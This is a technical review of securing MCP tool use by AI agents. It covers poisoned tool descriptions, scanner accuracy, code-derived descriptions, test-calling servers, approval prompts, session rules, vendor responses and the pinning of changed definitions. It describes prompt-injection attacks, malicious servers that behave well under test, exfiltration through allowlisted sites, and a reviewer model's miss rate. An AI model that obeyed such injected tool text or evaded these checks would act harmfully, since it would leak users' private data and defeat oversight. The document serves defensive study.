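The chance that a flagged tool is poisoned depends on how common poisoned tools are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 tools are poisoned. The scanner would flag about 44 of the 100 poisoned tools and about 713 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 6% of the 757 flagged tools would be poisoned, compared with about 0.6% (56) of the 9,243 that pass. A flagged tool is roughly six times as likely to be poisoned as a tool chosen at random, but it is still probably harmless. An agent that refused every flagged tool would reject about 16 harmless tools for each poisoned one.

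The 1% is an assumption, and the results change a lot with it.

| Assumed share of poisoned tools | Probability after a flag | Probability after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 41% | 6.2% |

The available evidence supports a low estimate. Kraishan's census found no openly poisoned descriptions on the 14,353 servers and put the upper limit at 0.027% of servers. That limit is too low, because Kraishan's program recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories. The program also searched for text patterns, and Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which did the same, missed more than half of the attacks. Roughly allowing for both problems raises the limit to about 0.2%, still well below 1%. Poisoned descriptions could be more common on servers outside the official registry.

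The scanner's detection rate is uncertain too, because the 45 scenarios are variations on published techniques, not a sample of attacks that criminals have used. Real attackers may be clumsier, in which case the scanner would catch more of their attacks. They may also read the scanner's public rules and design attacks that avoid them.

Agents usually connect to whole servers, which makes false alarms more likely. If each harmless description has a 7.2% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, a harmless server with ten tools has about a 53% chance of at least one. An agent that refused every server with a flag would be nearly useless. It is better to treat a flag as a reason to read the description closely or collect stronger evidence.

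### Writing a new description from the code

If the source code is available, an agent doesn't have to rely on the author's description. TRUSTDESC, the system that Ye and colleagues built to replace sellers' descriptions, starts by finding the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. It then traces that function through the rest of the program and deletes code the tool can never reach. Without this step, a model may describe abilities the tool doesn't have. For example, one charting tool contained gridline-styling code that no call could activate, and even a strong model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, listed styling as a feature when given that code.

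A tool's author could hide advertising or instructions in its code, so TRUSTDESC first removes all comments, shortens function and variable names to 20 characters, and filters promotional words out of those names. A language model then writes a description from what is left.

The last step tests the draft. A model turns the draft's claims into small tasks, an agent carries them out with the real tool, and a model compares the results with the claims. According to one draft, a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent entered a formula without the sign, the tool returned an error, so TRUSTDESC corrected the description.

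In tests by Ye and colleagues, an agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the new descriptions, each took 25.7 seconds and cost 1.3 cents. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each cost 10.6 cents. This time and money is spent only once per description, and seems small next to the time a person would need to read the code.

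The new descriptions also included limits that the originals had left out, such as the spreadsheet tool's block on certain unsafe formulas. An agent using the original description would try such a formula, get an error, and then write the same formula with a more general tool, which bypassed the block. With the new description, the agent could reject the task at the start.

The method protects against poisoned text almost by design, because the model that writes the new descriptions never sees the originals. None of the harmful or misleading wording from seven published attacks appeared in the new descriptions. Attacks through the names in the code also had little effect. Their success rate of 45% to 67% is the share of trials in which an agent chose the renamed tool over the original, and chance alone would give 50%.

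From a tool's description, agents can evidently judge what the tool does better than how safe it is. Ye and colleagues made copies of 12 tools with the security checks removed and let each compete with its original. Agents chose the weakened copy 41.6% of the time, but when the copy lacked two features instead, they chose it only 14.5% of the time.

TRUSTDESC also deals only with false descriptions and assumes that the code itself is not malicious. Ye and colleagues leave malicious programs, such as one that secretly copies files, to malware scanners. DCIChecker covers part of this gap, since it found all 40 undeclared data leaks that its makers constructed as tests. But both methods read published code, and the operator of a remote server can run different code.

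### Testing a server before relying on it

When an agent can't read the code, it can still try the tool and watch what happens. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, describe software that sits between an agent and its servers and revises its trust in each server as experience accumulates. It works in three stages:

1. Before the first real call, a language model reads the tool definitions and invents test inputs that contain no user data, by default four for each tool. MCPShield sends these to the server. The model then judges whether each reply fits the tool's description and whether it contains suspicious instructions. If the model objects to more than half of the replies, MCPShield rejects the server. Otherwise the model reviews all the results together and decides whether to admit it.
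2. During a real call, the server runs in a restricted environment with a list of files and network addresses that it may use. MCPShield blocks anything else, and the model reviews a log of what the server did.
3. After five real calls, the model begins to compare recent behaviour with those first five. It repeats the comparison every three calls and can withdraw trust if the server's behaviour has come to conflict with its description.

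In tests with 76 malicious servers and six models, MCPShield raised the average share of attacks that failed from 10.05% to 95.30%. Its first stage caught most of the servers that were malicious from the start, but far fewer of those that behaved normally for several calls before becoming malicious.

Protection on this scale is of little use if MCPShield also rejects harmless servers, and how often it does so varies widely between models. It wrongly rejected 2.35% of harmless servers when GPT-4o-mini made the judgements and 29.41% when Qwen3-235B did. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gains in security do not come from over-refusal, which is fair for GPT-4o-mini but hard to accept for Qwen3-235B. The percentages appear to come from fewer than twenty harmless servers, so they are imprecise.

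Comparing two of the models shows why both errors matter. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B each stopped about 98% of attacks, averaged over the six groups of tests, but Gemini rejected only 3.21% of harmless servers, about a ninth of Qwen's rate. If 1% of servers were malicious, a server rejected by Gemini would have a 24% chance of being malicious, compared with about 3% for one rejected by Qwen.

The first stage typically uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary interaction with the server. That is reasonable for a server that an agent will use every day, but it makes little sense for one it will use only once to get a weather forecast.

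MCPShield marks its test calls as tests, so a malicious server can recognise them and behave well. Some servers in the experiments did this, performing their hidden file operations only during real calls. The first stage caught between 38% and 100% of these servers, depending on the model, and the second stage caught the rest. But the second stage requires control over the machine running the server, which users of remote servers don't have.

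Removing the mark from test calls would make them harder to detect but also more dangerous, because a test call to a payment tool might make a real payment. Test calls are therefore best suited to tools that look things up, although those tools need testing least.

### Weighing one call against the harm it could do

None of this evidence is conclusive, so the agent has to decide how much doubt it can accept. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) propose dividing a system's trust in its information and plan by the risk of the action. If the ratio is high enough, the agent proceeds. If it is very low, the system blocks the action. In between, the system asks the user.

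Trust and risk have no natural units, so it is easier to compare the expected benefit of calling the tool with the expected harm. Let *p* be the probability that the tool is malicious, *H* the harm the call does if it is, and *V* the value of the call if the tool is benign, relative to the best alternative, such as another tool or doing the task without one. The call is worth making when (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pH*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *V* / (*V* + *H*).

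Because *V* and *H* depend on the call, the same tool can pass on one call and fail on another. Suppose an agent working for a lawyer finds a tool that searches public regulations. A scan of the tool's description found nothing suspicious, so the agent puts *p* at 0.6%. The agent could send a few general search terms, or the full text of a client's confidential contract to get better matches.

| Invented figures | Search terms only | Search with the contract |
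|---|---|---|
| Value if the tool is honest | $2 | $10 |
| Harm if it is malicious | $20 | $50,000 |
| Expected value at *p* = 0.6% | $1.99 | $9.94 |
| Expected harm at *p* = 0.6% | $0.12 | $300 |
| Highest acceptable *p* | 9.1% | 0.02% |

The agent should make the first call and not the second. Both decisions would stay the same even if its estimate of *p* were off by a factor of ten in either direction. At 6%, sending the search terms would still do an expected $1.20 of harm for a value of $1.88. At 0.06%, sending the contract would still cost $30 on average for a benefit of $10. The rule is therefore useful even when the probability is little better than a guess, as long as the harms differ this much.

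Neither call changes anything, so both are read-only under the annotations. But a correct `readOnlyHint` would be no reason to send the contract, because the hint indicates whether the tool modifies its environment, and the danger here is that the agent discloses the contract.

A third option is to ask the user, but this takes up their attention. If an interruption costs the lawyer $1, asking about the first call isn't worthwhile, because it could save at most 12 cents on average. Asking about the second call is worthwhile if the lawyer may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the law firm runs the server itself. The agent can also change the call. For example, it could describe the type of contract but leave out the names and terms, which would keep much of the benefit and remove most of the harm.

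The $20 in the first column is based on the assumption that a malicious tool could do nothing worse than return a misleading answer. A tool's risk depends on what else the agent can use, so the agent should re-estimate *H* whenever it gains a powerful new tool, even if the search tool has not changed.

The probability that a tool misbehaves can also depend on how much harm it could do, because an attacker can choose when to act. A malicious server may answer low-stakes requests correctly and misbehave only when it receives a valuable one. A hundred accurate searches of public regulations would be good evidence that the next such search will be accurate, but little evidence of what the server would do with a contract.

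## Limiting the harm a newly added tool can cause

Even when an agent can't tell whether a tool is safe, the host can limit what the tool can do. It can ask the user before a call, refuse certain combinations of calls, confine a local server to part of the computer, or block most of its network access. These measures don't depend on the agent judging the tool correctly, but they interrupt users or block useful work.

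### What an approval prompt shows

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. It also recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before sending them, so that the user can notice what data is about to be shared.

Many products show less than that. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions shows little more than "Allow this action?", while the coding agent Claude Code shows the raw command, which technical users can judge but others usually can't. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that no client displayed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts.

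The most serious thing a dialog can omit about a new tool is a parameter, because parameters carry the user's data to the server. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compares how several clients handled poisoned tools. Cursor hid the stolen data from the user, as it had in Invariant Labs' demonstration. In Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline, the agent refused to read the files, so the attack failed regardless of what any dialog would have shown.

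A complete prompt can still be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative prompts. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

A confirmation prompt also doesn't show what led the model to make a call. Suppose an agent requests approval to send a file to an unfamiliar address with a trusted email tool. The dialog looks the same whether the call resulted from the user's own request, a line in a new tool's definition, or a web page the agent read earlier. Shaikh and Montaruli note that in Agno, a framework that can require confirmation before a tool runs, the user checks the action but not the text that induced it. A host can't easily supply the missing information, because the model processes everything in its context together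 and keeps no record of which sentence led to which call. The host could at least list the untrusted sources that entered the context before the call.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently push back more when asked about the direction of the work.

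Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because none of their own data was at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline over a session, because it was the same for early and late prompts.

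*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The most common kind was access to the internet, external services or connected tools, which 36% often approved this way. This category includes most MCP servers. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others, and the gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers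 who inspected line-by-line changes to code were more careful about several kinds of action, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. Even among new users, about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

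### Letting a second model approve

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making a different arrangement the default, in which a second model reviews the agent's calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. If a file contains an instruction to post the user's passwords to some address and the agent tries to follow it, the reviewer sees the attempt but not the file, and compares the attempt with what the user asked for. The reviewer doesn't need to know which text caused the call, and that text can't persuade it.

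In Anthropic's tests, an early version of the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 calls from its employees' work. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, usually because it read too much permission into something the user had said. If one call in a thousand were dangerous, the reviewer would block about five harmless calls for each dangerous one it caught. That is tolerable because a block doesn't end the task. Claude looks for another way, and the user decides only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

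The version Anthropic tested against the 1,053 testers stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his blog posts, Willison accepts that this is better than constant prompts but doubts that it can stop every attack. He imagines a software package whose instructions include fetching model files with a particular program, which secretly copies all the data it can reach, before running the tests. The command looks like a normal step in the user's task, and nothing in it reveals the theft. A call to a new tool can be deceptive in the same way, which is a reason to limit what the agent could lose in a session.

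### Risk as a property of the session

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It can send data out, for example in a web request, an image address or a link that the user clicks.

An attacker can steal private data through an agent that can read that data, read outside content and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft, though not other harm, such as deleted files. Willison usually favours removing the ability to send data out, because an agent that can't read private data or outside content is much less useful.

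A new remote tool can supply two of the conditions by itself. Its definition puts a stranger's text in the model's context, and the arguments of every call go to a machine the stranger controls. The only remaining condition is private data, which most useful sessions soon include.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers quote a proposed rule that once untrusted content has entered a session, the host should block any action that could send data out, or require a person's approval for it. A less restrictive version applies only once private data has entered too. To apply this version, the host must track whether the session contains untrusted text and whether it contains private data, and identify which calls can send data out.

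Suppose an agent already has a local file tool and an email tool. The user adds a remote currency server and asks the agent to total the March invoices in euros and email the result to an accountant.

| Step | Untrusted text in context? | Private data in context? | Can it send data out? | Host's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the currency tool's definition | Yes, from now on | No | No | Allow |
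| Ask the currency server for today's dollar–euro rate | Yes | No | Yes | Allow |
| Read the invoices with the file tool | Yes | Yes, from now on | No | Allow |
| Call the currency tool with the invoices' text in a `note` parameter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Block |
| Email the total to the accountant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask the user |

The fourth step happens because the currency tool's description included an instruction to attach the source document "for accurate rounding". The host can block the call without recognizing that the stated reason is false, using only the facts that the session contains private data and that the call would leave the computer. The user loses nothing if the call is blocked, since the agent already has the exchange rate and can do the multiplication itself.

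Blocking the email would make the task fail, so the host instead shows the user the full address and message and waits for approval. The interruption is justified because the currency tool's description could have changed the address, as a tool description did in Invariant Labs' email experiment.

If the agent had read the invoices first, the request for the exchange rate would also have triggered a question. An agent can avoid some of these questions by getting what it needs from untrusted servers before it opens private files.

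The rule becomes a nuisance in long sessions, because once private data is in the context, the host must treat every later outgoing call as a possible leak. A user asked about each one will probably start approving by habit. Starting a new session for each task helps. The host can also keep untrusted text away from the main agent. Salerno and colleagues describe a system by Kravchenko and colleagues that processes such text in a temporary branch of the conversation, returns only a checked, structured result, and discards the rest. In the currency example, the result would be a single number, which cannot contain an instruction.

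The host also needs to know which tools can send data out, and annotations help only if the host trusts the server. The host can also wrongly judge an action to be safe. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user's own inbox without approval. As Willison recounts, those emails could contain images hosted on an attacker's site, and opening a message sent data there in the image request.

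MCP keeps no record of what an agent has read. In the July 2026 version of the protocol, each request is independent of earlier ones, and Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that companies must now inspect every call instead of relying on a check when the connection starts. A company gateway that checks each request separately can examine its destination and arguments, but it can't detect that the agent opened the invoices a minute earlier unless the host sends it that information.

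### Isolation, credentials, networks and names

A session rule fails if the host misses an outgoing call. Some controls still work in that case because they limit what the agent or server can do.

Running a local server in a sandbox, which gives it access to only certain files and network addresses, removes most of the permissions it would get from the user's account. A sandboxed currency server can't read the user's login keys or delete a folder, even if its author designed it to. But a sandbox doesn't stop the model from following an instruction in the server's tool description to fetch the keys with a file tool that runs outside the sandbox. It also doesn't protect against a remote server, because that server doesn't run on the user's machine. Anthropic adds that sandboxes need upkeep, because each new capability has to be configured.

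Many tools act through an account, and narrow credentials limit how much of that account they can use. The US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a case in which GitHub's MCP server received access to all of a user's code repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. A credential for the public repository alone would have prevented this by keeping the agent out of the private one, but it would not have protected the public repository from damage. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials tied to non-production accounts with strict spending limits, which cap the loss if someone steals the credentials.

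Network limits can stop a data leak even after an attacker has manipulated the model. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests but doesn't try to keep injected instructions out of what ChatGPT reads. Willison likes it because it relies on fixed rules that injected instructions can't override.

Such limits are often lists of permitted addresses, and attackers look for one they can exploit. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only certain sites, but these included Anthropic's file storage service. Researchers at the security company Prompt Armor got the agent to upload a user's files there under the attacker's account. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can record incoming requests.

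A new remote tool creates the same problem, because the network has to let calls reach the tool's operator and any text parameter in those calls can hold private data. So a list of permitted addresses can't keep the invoices from the currency server's operator, though it protects them from everyone else.

Hosts can also prevent confusion between tools with the same name. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends measures such as adding a server identifier to the front of each name, so that the model can tell one `search` tool from another. Pydantic AI is stricter and refuses to register duplicates. This stops a malicious tool from replacing a trusted one, but it also causes problems for a user with two legitimate servers that both offer `search`. Neither method stops a malicious tool with a different name, such as `better_search`, from influencing the model through its description.

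### Twelve configurations without a deliberate check

Developers often build agents on a framework, a library that connects a model to its tools, so a check in a popular framework would protect many products. Shaikh and Montaruli audited eleven frameworks, as well as direct use of OpenAI's API, and found no such check in any of them.

None of the code that passes tool descriptions to the model checked them for embedded instructions, web addresses or encoded text. The frameworks also offered no length limit, no list of approved descriptions and no comparison with earlier versions. Three of the twelve projects had published a security policy, but none of the three policies mentioned tool poisoning.

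A few features look like defences but serve other purposes. Pydantic AI, for example, checks that a tool's input schema is correctly structured, but it accepts any wording in the description, which is free text. In the attack tests, attacks succeeded at nearly the same overall rate in nine of the configurations, as one would expect if none of them filtered anything. The exceptions had mechanical causes. AG2, for instance, had the lowest rate because its tool-running component rarely completed the outgoing call an attack needed.

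The audit covers about a quarter of the frameworks that support MCP. It also provides little information about finished applications, whose makers can add their own checks.

### Why the vendors declined to change anything

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli privately sent two reports to LangChain and one each to Microsoft, deepset and the maintainers of the official MCP software kit. The organisations rejected all five, for different reasons.

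In response to a report about tools that change after approval, the MCP maintainers said that protection comes from the host reviewing tool calls, not from a notification that the attacker controls. They are right that a malicious server can't be relied on to announce its own changes, but their answer depends on hosts carrying out the review. As Yao and colleagues found, hosts often let destructive tools run without review, and when hosts do ask for approval, users often give it out of habit.

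LangChain said that its library should pass on information exactly as the server specified it, and that validation belongs elsewhere. This is a reasonable principle for a library, because tools would behave unpredictably if each framework edited descriptions in its own way, and simple scanners are too unreliable to decide what to remove. A library could, however, attach a warning for the application and leave the text alone. The second report described how LangChain silently skips the check of a call's arguments against the tool's input schema, which LangChain said was intended. The principle fits this case less well, because a library can check arguments without changing them.

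Microsoft replied that an attacker targeting its AutoGen framework would already have to control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The company deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, also expects users to vet a third-party server as they would any other outside service, though it agreed to explain the risk better in its documentation.

This position is sound for a company that writes both its agent and its servers, because an attacker who controls the server has already broken in. It works badly for an agent that connects at runtime to a stranger's server that nobody has vetted. The comparison with other outside services is also incomplete, because an ordinary service returns data to code that a developer wrote, while an MCP server also supplies text that a model may follow as instructions.

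Each organisation can argue that the check belongs somewhere else. But a developer who installs one of these frameworks and connects a public server gets no check on the server's descriptions unless they add one.

### The NSA's guidance

The National Security Agency (NSA) released its guidance on 20 May 2026, mainly for organisations that use MCP for sensitive work. Like the vendors, the NSA leaves most of the security work to the people who build and run these systems, since the protocol can't enforce security itself. It doesn't consider a server trusted just because someone has configured it. It recommends placing agents, plugins, models and users in separate trust zones, and treating every tool's output as untrusted, even if someone has vetted the tool. It also advises caution about discovering tools at runtime unless the system can verify a tool's origin or authorisation.

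Much of the practical advice is about which data each tool may access. Tools from the public internet can work with public data such as weather reports, but an organisation should separate and control the tools that handle health or financial records. For private data, the NSA prefers that an organisation run the server on its own machines. It also recommends filtering outgoing traffic so that it can reach only specific addresses, and logging every call with its exact parameters. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

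Under these rules, the public currency server would never share a session with the invoices. The user, or a separate agent without access to the files, would look up the exchange rate and pass it on. This prevents the leak without an approval prompt but adds a little work. It adds more when a task needs private and public information together at every step. The NSA's example of MCP's usefulness is a travel assistant that starts from the user's current location and then finds an airport, visa rules and flights. With strict zones, somebody would have to decide in advance how much of the user's location and plans each outside tool may receive.

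## Checking whether an approved tool's definition has changed

A user who approves a tool approves the definition the host has at that moment. But the server sends the definition again whenever the client asks for the list of tools, and the text can be different each time. Security researchers call a harmful change after approval a "rug pull."

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways in which an approved server can become unsafe. Its operator can swap a tool's description, redirect traffic to another machine, or put a back door in the code. Someone can also compromise a component the server depends on, or make a series of small edits, none of which looks alarming by itself. The client can detect a swapped description because the new text arrives in the tool list. If the code changes but the definition doesn't, the tool list won't reveal it, so other checks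 are needed.

### What the July 2026 specification requires

The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time. The set must not vary between connections, but it may depend on the credentials sent with the request, so an administrator might see more tools than a guest.

Each list comes with a freshness period, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes the period as a hint about how long the client can reuse its copy. The server may change its tools before the period ends, and a client that fails to get a new list may keep using the old one. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, servers built with the official Python kit send a period of zero by default, which lets the client fetch a new list whenever it needs one.

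A server that supports change notices is advised, but not required, to send one when its tool list changes. As Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) page explains, the notice goes only to clients that have opened a subscription and requested that type of notice. If the connection to a local server breaks, the client has to subscribe again, because the server doesn't keep a record of the subscription. The notice also doesn't include what changed, so the client must fetch the list to find out.

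The rules on notices, freshness periods and consistent lists work only if the server follows them. A malicious server can change a description without sending a notice, or show a clean tool list to a security scanner and a poisoned one to users. The scanner's operator would find the second deception hard to prove, because a server may legitimately show different tools to a scanner that has its own account.

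The specification doesn't require clients to compare a new tool definition with the approved one or to ask for approval again. The maintainers of the official software kit instead rely on hosts to review tool calls. A host can also detect a changed definition without the server's cooperation, because it receives the full text at every refresh.

### The MCPoison flaw

In the best-documented case where an approval stayed in effect after the approved item changed, the item was the command that starts a server, not a tool definition. A project opened in the code editor Cursor can include a file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command to run on the user's computer, and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once.

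Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied a user's approval of an MCP configuration entry to the entry's name alone. An attacker who could edit a shared project could add an entry that ran `echo`, a harmless command that prints text, and wait for a colleague to approve it. The attacker could then replace the command with one that gave them remote control of the colleague's machine. Cursor would run the new command without asking whenever the colleague opened the project.

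The three researchers, who work for the security company Check Point, told Cursor about the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the problem, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers an approval prompt. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10.

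Cursor's fix ties approval to the content of the entry. Few products do the same for tool definitions. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined what eight pieces of MCP software did at the end of September 2026 when an approved tool's input schema widened to accept new inputs. None of the six whose behaviour could be determined required approval again. In the official TypeScript kit, for example, an application receives the changed list only if its developer has chosen to handle it, and the kit doesn't identify what changed. The documentation for the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, describes no such check. An older version of the scanner mcp-scan stored a fingerprint of only the description, so it missed changes to the parameters.

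### How often servers change

If servers rarely changed, a host could ask the user about every change without interrupting them often. Two studies of the official registry give some idea of how often they change.

Kraishan's census compared successive registry entries for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Between versions, 51.1% of them changed their description, software packages or network addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server kept its identifiers while its description or destination changed. Silent changes can be harmless, because the category includes every edited description, even a corrected typo, and 36.4% of the servers had edited theirs.

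The most worrying group is the 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but a client can't distinguish them from a takeover, which would look the same in the registry. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code. Kraishan's preferred explanation is that careless development causes both, which would make frequent change a better indicator of a server's quality than of its author's intentions.

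*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the same registry through 120 snapshots over the 89 days to 28 July 2026. In that time, 75.2% of entries never changed. Over a typical 30-day period, 11.9% of entries changed, and 3.3% had a change to their description. The 5% of servers with the most changes accounted for 61% of all changes.

The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. Kraishan's 51.1% excludes servers with only one version. The equivalent share of all 21,643 servers in the registry is 21%, close to the 25% of entries that changed in Bharti's study, although the studies cover different periods and fields.

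Neither study has data on tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store them. None of the 72,606 version records in Kraishan's census contains one, and the descriptions that Bharti tracked are summaries of the whole server, limited to 100 characters. A server's developer could rewrite all its tool definitions without updating its registry entry, or publish ten new versions with identical definitions. The studies therefore measure how often servers change in general, which is related to how often definitions change but could be much higher or lower.

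Bharti's data also shows that new servers change most often. Among servers observed for at least ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A user who can wait a few weeks before connecting a newly published server will have fewer changes to review.

Bharti tested whether it would be enough to recheck only the servers that change often, by ranking servers on their past changes and then looking at a later period. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. It would also have missed every server that arrived after the ranking, and those accounted for roughly half of the changed descriptions. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its fingerprint changes. This also suits an individual host, since comparing fingerprints takes almost no computation.

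### Pinning a definition

Pinning means storing a fingerprint of the approved definition and comparing later versions with it. A host can do it in six steps:

1. Put the definition in a standard form. MCP messages use JSON, a text format in which the order of the fields and the spacing between them have no meaning, so two identical definitions can arrive as different text. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, a proposed security layer for MCP, uses a published standard that sorts the fields, removes the spacing between them and writes 1.0 as 1.
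2. Compute a hash of the result. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different one.
3. Store the hash when the user approves the tool, along with the full text. The hash alone can reveal that something changed, but not what.
4. Compare hashes every time the client refreshes the list, before the model reads the new text.
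5. If the hashes differ, show the user the old and new text with the differences marked.
6. Hold the tool until someone has reviewed the change. The server's unchanged tools can stay available.

Small errors in these steps can cause false alarms or let attacks through. When Bharti checked a scanner's stored hashes against the registry, 34 of 781 apparent mismatches were false, because one program had removed surrounding spaces before hashing and the other hadn't. The model should also receive exactly the text that was hashed. If the host drops certain characters for the comparison but passes them to the model, an attacker can put instructions in those characters.

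The hash should cover everything that the host or the model relies on. Sharif's hash covers a tool's name, description and input schema, and the author's web address. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for software that inspects MCP traffic, covers only the description and the schema. Neither covers annotations, so a server could relabel a destructive tool as read-only without changing its hash.

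A check can also miss a change when no earlier hash is stored. In Sharif's design, the client stores each hash under the server's address and the tool's name, and if it finds no hash there, it saves the current one. If a host copied this step without the signature checks Sharif also requires, a server that moved to a new address would not have its definitions compared with the old ones. Kraishan therefore recommends pinning the address as well, and wants the registry to require renewed consent when the address changes. Microsoft's draft has a similar weakness. If a comparison fails, its change detector adopts the current definitions as the new baseline and reports no change, although the same document requires every component to block when in doubt.

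Hosts should also keep fingerprints after a server disappears from the registry. Bharti recorded 778 cases in which a server disappeared and later returned, usually unchanged. In 12 of those cases, the server's description had changed. A host that had deleted its records while the server was missing would have treated it as new.

ChatGPT already pins tool definitions for the whole platform. In the OpenAI community forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez complained that a small change to a tool's description never appeared in ChatGPT. Someone replied that ChatGPT keeps a reviewed snapshot of each published tool's definition, and that developers must submit changes for a new review. Users can keep using the tool in the meantime, but the model still reads the old description, which can become wrong. If a weather server switches from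 Fahrenheit to Celsius and updates its description, the model will misreport the temperature until the review is finished.

### Five changes to an approved server

Suppose a user has approved a weather server with one tool, `get_weather`, which takes a location. The server's tool list then changes in one of the following ways.

| Change | Effect on the tool's fingerprint | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
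| Different spacing between the fields | None, after step 1 | Continue |
| A new optional parameter | Changes | Continue with the approved parameters, and review before using the new one |
| A rewritten description | Changes | Hold the tool and show the difference |
| A label changed from destructive to read-only | Changes only if the hash covers annotations | Keep treating the tool as destructive until someone reviews the label |
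| A second tool | None | Keep the new tool away from the model until the user approves it |

None of these changes needs to stop the whole agent, and only the rewritten description should stop it from using `get_weather`.

Unlike spacing between fields, spacing inside a description is preserved in the standard form, so changing that spacing changes the hash. A host can safely replace repeated ordinary spaces with one before hashing, provided it gives the model the same cleaned text. Cursor is right to be stricter about commands, where a space can separate two arguments and change what the computer does.

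A new optional parameter gives an agent another way to send data to the server, although software developers usually consider such a change harmless because existing calls still work. A `units` parameter that accepts only "metric" or "imperial" can reveal very little, while a free-text parameter called `context` could carry the user's whole conversation. The host can avoid an interruption by continuing to show the model the approved definition, so that calls contain the same kinds of data as before. This wouldn't work for a new required parameter, because the server would reject calls without it.

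Microsoft's draft rates changes to a tool's description inconsistently. Its check for rug pulls rates any such change as critical, but its separate table of changes rates it as informative, below a new optional parameter, which gets a warning. The table's ratings seem to depend on whether a change would break existing software, which new wording wouldn't do. The table is misleading as a guide to security, because the description is the most obvious place for an attacker to put instructions.

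A changed annotation needs a review only if it makes the tool look safer, such as a change from destructive to read-only. If the annotation changes from read-only to destructive, the host can start asking for confirmation immediately.

A host can easily miss an added second tool because the fingerprint of `get_weather` stays the same. If the host automatically stores a hash for any tool it hasn't seen before, it would accept the new tool without asking the user. The new tool's description could interfere with the user's other tools even if the agent never called it. The host therefore has to pin the list of approved tools as well as each definition.

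### The review load for ten servers

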